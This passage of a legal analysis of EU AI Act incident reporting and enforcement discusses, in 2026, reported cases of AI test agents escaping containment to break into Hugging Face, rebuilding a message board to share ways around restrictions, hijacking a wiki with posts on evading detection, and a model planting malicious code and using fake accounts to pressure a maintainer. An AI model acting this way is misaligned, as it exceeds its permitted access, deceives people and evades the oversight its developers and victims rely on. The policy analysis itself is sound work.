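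The analysis of causes can come later. It must describe the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also mention connected patterns, such as near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI's July statement includes part of this analysis, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The Code would also require OpenAI to explain why its monitoring did not stop them.

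The company must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also keep its records for at least five years. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. If the Hugging Face intrusion had counted as resolved on 26 August, the final report would have been due by 25 October.

In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, but providers still face legal risk.

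### A definition written for systems

Article 55 applies to models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes incidents with models, so it does not explain how to apply the definition to them.

Article 55(1)(c) is better read as requiring a model provider to report when a system that runs on its model causes the harm. A literal reading would make the provision nearly useless, because a model is only a component of a system. Recital 115 supports the broader reading, as it refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". OpenAI's models ran with tools and network connections that let them act, and this combination was a system even though OpenAI had built it only for testing.

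Thieves can copy a model's weights without any AI system malfunctioning, so under the Act alone, a company could argue that it has nothing to report until someone uses the stolen model to cause harm. The Code counts the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company must report within five days.

The intrusion also fits poorly into the list of harms. Nobody died or fell ill, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The agents reached internal credentials and five customer datasets that appeared related to the test. This could have infringed fundamental rights if the datasets contained personal data, but nothing published suggests that they did. Serious harm to property is the most plausible category, since Hugging Face had to contain the attack and investigate its compromised systems. However, the draft guidance on high-risk systems mainly covers damage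 that makes property unusable.

The Code avoids the problem by treating a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. But the Code is voluntary and cannot add a fifth harm to the Act's list. Meta, which did not sign the Code, could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that destroys nothing and exposes no personal data. A court might reject that argument, because recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks that Article 55 is meant to address. The legislators could settle the question by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to Article 3(49).

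### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. He adds that Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

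Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They consider this intrusion reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The best reason to agree with them is that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release. The tested version refused fewer dangerous requests than the public one, but the Commission treats later changes by the same developer as part of the same model.

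OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion primarily to the prototype, so the company could argue that Sol played a minor role. The duty to report still applies unless Sol contributed nothing of importance, because the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes.

If the prototype had acted alone, the duty would be much less certain. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing of this kind, might count as placing a model on the market. It said it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

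An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, as a second theory, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the intrusion had affected Hugging Face customers in the EU. The theory makes sense as policy, since an outside victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. One could also reasonably say that breaking into another company is no longer "testing", whatever the developer intended.

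But the end of the exemption does not by itself create a duty to report. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it, and a model that escapes against the developer's will has not been supplied. The exception for testing under real-world conditions does not cover an accidental escape either, because Article 3(57) describes such tests as planned efforts to gather data.

The Commission's strongest argument is that OpenAI is already the provider of other models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(c) requires such providers to report "serious incidents" without stating that a released model must have caused them, and recital 115 mentions incidents that occur during development. On this reading, OpenAI would have to report an escape by a secret prototype, but a new company with no model on the EU market would not, even if its prototype did the same damage. Küsters suggests closing this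 gap through guidance on Article 55, the Code or a separate mechanism, but guidance could not impose the duty on a company that the Act does not cover.

### Near misses before the intrusion

Several earlier events at OpenAI caused less harm but pointed to the same weakness. Küsters describes how agents in separate test runs used an internal OpenAI tool as a message board to share ways around the restrictions. OpenAI noticed only about two months later, when unusual traffic caused an outage. The company cleared the board and fixed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually led to the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

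Even if OpenAI had recognised the message board as a near miss when it first cleared the board, the Act would not have required a report, because nobody outside the company had suffered harm. If the Act did require companies to report near misses, a five-day deadline would probably still have been too long to protect Hugging Face, because the model rebuilt the board so quickly. An early report could still have helped others. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and a warning from the AI Office might have prompted it to check its test environments.

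The clearest near misses outside the company happened in the spring. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) describes how agents that were only allowed to read an old programming website found a way to write on it. They made more than 18,000 posts, including some on how to get around restrictions and avoid detection. In May, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for ways to exploit a flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

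Outside researchers made both cases public. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report on RubyGems. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote in mid-September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both outlets cite the same warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so they may have interpreted the same remarks differently.

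If OpenAI did report the wiki, it probably did more than the Act required. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds none of the four harms in the case. The owner of a dormant website lost control of it for weeks, but that harm was hardly serious.

Hennis also points out that near misses appear in the Code but not in the Act. A signatory must consider them when looking for systemic risks. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must review its safety framework and update the Model Report it has given the AI Office. The Office can learn of some near misses this way, but only if the company notices them and considers them important enough. The reporting deadlines in Commitment 9 do not apply to near misses.

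### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Another incident in July 2026 happened outside the developer's laboratory, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with an internet connection and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

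The institute would not have had to report this under the AI Act. It did not develop the model, and the Act requires organisations that use AI to report serious incidents only when the system is high-risk. Anthropic would have had to report it if Mythos 5 was already on the EU market and the event was a serious incident.

The attempt to plant malicious code probably was not a serious incident, because it led to none of the four harms and a failed attempt is not a cybersecurity breach. It would have been one if the project had accepted the code and the code had then shut down a power station in the EU. Anthropic would then have had two days to report after becoming aware of its model's involvement, so it would have depended on the institute to tell it quickly. The Act does not oblige a foreign testing body to do so.

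The test is still important evidence about the model. When the institute repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. A Code signatory should treat such a result as a reason to review its risk assessment, whether or not it has to file an incident report.

### When a customer causes the harm

Suppose a criminal uses GPT-6.2 Astra to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. If the criminal probably could not have succeeded without the model, it indirectly led to the death, even though OpenAI neither planned nor approved the attack. OpenAI would then have to report the incident within ten days of learning that its model was involved. If the criminal used the model only to correct the spelling in a ransom note, OpenAI would have nothing to report because the model did not cause the death.

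A business customer's product can cause harm in the same way. If the product is a high-risk system, the customer, as its provider, reports to the national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer may have to report the same event to the AI Office. The two reports would differ because the customer knows how it set up the product and the developer knows how the model behaves. If the product is not high-risk, the developer's report may be the only one the AI Act requires.

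The developer often cannot tell what happened. OpenAI can search its records of a criminal's conversations once the police or a journalist identifies the attack, but Mistral cannot see what someone does with a downloaded copy of Large 4. The Code therefore suggests watching police reports, news coverage and social media, and calls on companies to make it easy for customers and others to report incidents. A developer need not investigate every crime that might have involved AI, but one that ignores credible warnings would struggle to show that it keeps track of serious incidents, as Article 55 requires.

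### Public or confidential reports

The Act does not require anyone to publish an incident report or inform the victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" after the attack and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Companies that run similar tests, or whose systems a model might attack, cannot learn from a report that only the AI Office can read. Publication also lets outsiders correct a company's account of its own failure. This matters because independent researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed what happened at the German wiki.

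Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones. The comparison is useful because the most dangerous AI tests also take place before release. It works less well for detection, since people notice a plane crash, but an AI agent can misuse a website for weeks before anyone finds out.

There are good reasons to keep some information secret, at least at first. OpenAI's models had escaped through a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. If OpenAI had published the details before a fix was available, criminals could have attacked any other company that used the software. Companies may also report more frankly if their reports are confidential. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the intrusion, so OpenAI's lawyers have a strong reason to remove candid statements from anything the public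 will read. Article 55(3) protects trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give the AI Office.

A duty to report every near miss could also overwhelm the Office, even with the 38 additional staff that Fortune (2026) reported in July. Suppose a developer runs a million automated tasks a day, and five involve a real attempt to escape. A monitor that catches all five but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tasks would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alert in 200 would be real, and the developer would have to separate the real alerts from the false ones before it could send the Office a useful report.

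A narrower duty would avoid most of this. It could cover any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment, whether or not harm follows. That would include the German wiki but not the thousands of attempts that a developer's own barriers stop. It would not include the attempted attack in the Mythos 5 test unless the duty also covered serious attempts against real people or organisations.

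*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals for incident reporting pursue different and sometimes conflicting goals. Quick reports help authorities contain an incident, while detailed public accounts help other developers prevent similar ones. The AI Office could serve both goals by receiving a confidential report within days and requiring a public version once the flaws are fixed. OpenAI's own technical report, published about five weeks after the company announced its role in the attack, shows that this is feasible.

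## Enforcement: the first information requests to model developers

The Commission's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, and by early December it had not gone beyond requesting information.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which supports that date. The later date of 29 August probably comes from a misunderstanding. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen,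 the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed on that day that the requests had already gone out.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received questions about safety, and that others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the Commission has published no list, and none of the three companies immediately replied to Euractiv.

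The safety questions covered how developers protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor the use of their models after release. These topics closely match the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so a company that had followed the Code should have had most of the answers on file.

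The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions. Developers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models released before August 2025, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

The AI Office called its letter a "simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and only a formal decision obliges it to reply. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction for models. It obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In practice the Commission may be more lenient, since Euractiv reports that it can send a second request before a company that has not replied risks a fine.

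### What has happened since

In October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had broken into other organisations during tests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the demand on 12 October. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Euronews, the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

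A Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI found in some of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any formal investigation of a model developer under the Act, any binding commitments or any fine.

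### The powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, and the AI Office does this on its behalf. National authorities can only ask the Commission to step in.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
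| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Demand compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

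To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Its experts could use GPT-6.2 Astra to try to break into a test network, as the UK AI Security Institute did, and compare the result with OpenAI's. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. However, the Act does not require the developer to wait for the result before releasing the model.

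Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" measures from a company, and such a request is in effect an order because a company that ignores it risks a fine. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model. Read literally, the article would let the Commission remove a model from the market with less evidence than it needs to demand safeguards. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law requires the milder measure where it is enough.

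A recall would also achieve little for a model with public weights. The Commission could order Mistral to stop offering Large 4 for download, but people who already have a copy could keep running it.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a model's developer before it requests information, access or measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could suit both sides after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI could promise specific controls on its test environments, for example, and the Commission would avoid a long dispute over whether the Act covers internal tests.

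### A fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover

Suppose a model developer had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the preceding financial year. Three per cent of that is €600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. Because this is more than €15 million, it is the maximum fine.

The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could in theory be fined €15 million, nearly four times its annual sales. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, although the fine must be proportionate.

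The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice, so signing the Code could reduce a fine. It must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

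### Complaints, whistleblowers and the scientific panel

The AI Office has set up several channels through which outsiders can report breaches. Gao describes one, a complaint tool that anyone can use for breaches within the Office's exclusive competence. For example, a user who believed that ChatGPT had failed to disclose that it was an AI could use it to complain under Article 85. The Office must take the complaint into account, but the user has no right to a particular outcome.

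Under Article 89, only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider. A recruitment firm could use this right if its supplier refused to provide documentation, but a job applicant rejected by the firm's tool could not. The complaint must identify the provider, describe the facts and explain which rules the provider has broken.

People who work with AI providers can make reports through a separate confidential tool. An OpenAI employee could have used it to report the message board where the company's agents shared ways around their restrictions. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That protection works through member states' national laws, so it would probably help an engineer in Dublin more than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI is headquartered.

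The scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work. According to Uuk, the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. No alert appears to have become public so far.

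### Who polices AI systems

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They can demand documents, test a system, and order its provider to correct or withdraw it. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves that last category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

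Article 75(1) makes exceptions for some systems that run on the same group's model, where a specialised authority is usually better placed to supervise them. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Case | Supervisor |
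|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models | AI Office |
| A recruitment firm's ranking tool built on an OpenAI model | National authority |
| An employer that uses a ranking tool made by OpenAI | National authority for the employer, AI Office for OpenAI |
| A medical device that runs on its maker's own general-purpose model | National authority |
| A chatbot built into a very large online platform | AI Office, even if another company made the model |

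The case in the third row would be awkwardly divided between two authorities. If the employer's use of the tool led to discrimination, one would investigate how the employer used it and the other how OpenAI built it. A national authority that suspects OpenAI can ask the AI Office to look into the case, and the Office must reply within four months. A job applicant could therefore wait up to four months just to learn whether anyone will investigate.

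Article 99 sets the maximum fines for systems. The last column applies them to the same company with €20 billion in turnover.

| Breach | Maximum | For €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €1.4 billion |
| Most duties for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |

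The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A software start-up with a turnover of €4 million could therefore be fined at most €120,000 for breaking most of the rules on high-risk systems, while a model developer of the same size could be fined up to €15 million. The amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

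The maximum fine for misleading the AI Office also depends on what the false statement is about. OpenAI would risk up to 3% of its turnover if the statement concerned a model, but only up to 1% if it concerned ChatGPT.

### Inspections, commitments and daily penalties

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over the systems it supervises than over models. Articles 75a to 75d, added in 2026, let the Office enter a company's business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

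The AI Office can enter premises only in the EU. It could search an American developer's office in Dublin, but the engineers and most of the original records may be in California. It can also order the company to preserve documents and give access to the system, and these orders are probably more useful against a developer whose staff work outside the EU.

A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the restaurant booking agent discussed earlier failed to disclose that it was an AI, for example, OpenAI could offer to add a notice to every email the agent sends. The AI Office could make that commitment binding and close the case without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It could reopen the case if OpenAI broke the commitment, if the facts changed materially, or if OpenAI had supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

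The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company submit to an inspection, answer a binding request or carry out a decision. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could owe up to €2.7 million for each day of delay, or about €82 million for 30 days.

Articles 91 to 93 and 101, which cover models, provide for neither inspections of premises nor daily penalties. The AI Office could therefore impose daily penalties on OpenAI for withholding information about ChatGPT, but only an ordinary fine for withholding information about the underlying model. This is strange, because the most serious risks that the Act addresses come from the models. The legislators probably wrote the powers over models in 2024 and did not revise them when they added the powers over systems two years later.

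### Staff and national authorities

The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. They also work on research funding, innovation policy and international cooperation, so the number dealing with enforcement is much smaller. Fortune reported 38 additional posts in July 2026, which would be a substantial increase, but no current total or separate enforcement budget is widely cited.

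Article 64 now requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. Fines go to the EU's general budget, although the Office can recover its costs from companies whose systems break the rules. The Office also drafts guidance and templates. In November 2026, for example, the Commission began consulting on the Office's template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that banks and public bodies must carry out.

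Testing models takes specialised staff as well as time. The UK institute spent five months building the network it used to test GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Office can hire outside experts and, according to Mätzler, has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. But it would still need its own staff to judge whether a developer had given those experts the right version of a model.

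National capacity is harder to assess. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. No later count is widely available. The figure probably understates how many countries were ready, because a country can choose its authorities without completing the notification. It also does not show whether those authorities had staff who could examine an AI system.

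EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities and the Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August. In countries where no authority is ready, a person who finds an unlabelled deepfake from a local business may have nobody to complain to, and the AI Office cannot take over the case. These countries still have some time to get an authority ready before the high-risk rules start.

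### The case that enforcement is too timid

In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU must be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

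The record supports the complaint about checking. All the known steps so far are questions to companies, and a company that misjudged its own model may give an honest but wrong answer. The Commission could have tested a model without waiting for the replies. Article 92 requires that the information gathered be insufficient only when the purpose of an evaluation is to check compliance. It also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, and two models breaking out of a test environment would be a reasonable occasion for one.

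The complaint about speed is less convincing so far. Under the DSA, the Commission sent the social network X its first formal request in October 2023, opened proceedings two months later and imposed a fine in December 2025. If it follows its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with investigations in December or January, it will have reached that stage about as quickly as it did with X.

But if a decision took a further two years, until late 2028, it would concern models that few people still used. OpenAI has already released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since the intrusion. Binding commitments would probably improve safety more than a large fine at the end, because they could take effect while the company was still using the same test methods.

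A shortage of staff may explain part of the caution. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over its resources and the pace of enforcement. The Commission also has a legal reason to be careful, because courts have not yet interpreted these articles. If it lost its first case by rushing, other developers could use the judgment against it for years.

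### The case that it overreaches

Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules can deal with rogue AI systems, Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports. Lawyers dispute that this is true of the summer's incidents, because the incidents happened during tests, which the Act largely exempts. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, Stanciuc reports. This theory could hold whether or not the intrusion was a "serious incident", and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the development of their models. As with the reporting duty, the theory is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased prototype.

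Timing is another difficulty, because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. The duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids penalties that were not in force when the company acted. OpenAI could therefore challenge a fine based only on the July intrusion, even if it had broken the rules. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment remained inadequate after 2 August, or that the company's answers to the requests were misleading.

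The US government's objection is broader. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In remarks summarised by Uuk, Virkkunen acknowledged that the US government also opposes international AI regulation because it fears harm to innovation, but she replied that innovation depends on trust, which well-designed rules build.

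Neither side has much evidence from enforcement. No developer has paid a fine or withdrawn a model under the Act, so the requests are unlikely to have done much damage to innovation. They do take time to answer, and Mätzler, whose clients have to answer them, considers them less simple than their title suggests. Supporting a claim of discrimination against American companies would require a list of recipients, which the Commission has not published. Even a neutral regulator would send many of its safety questions to American companies, because they develop many of the most capable models.

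The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, which gives it a political reason to be lenient with American companies. Nothing public shows that this has delayed the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the Commission could reduce suspicion of both favouritism and discrimination by publishing its criteria for choosing which developers to question, without revealing their answers.
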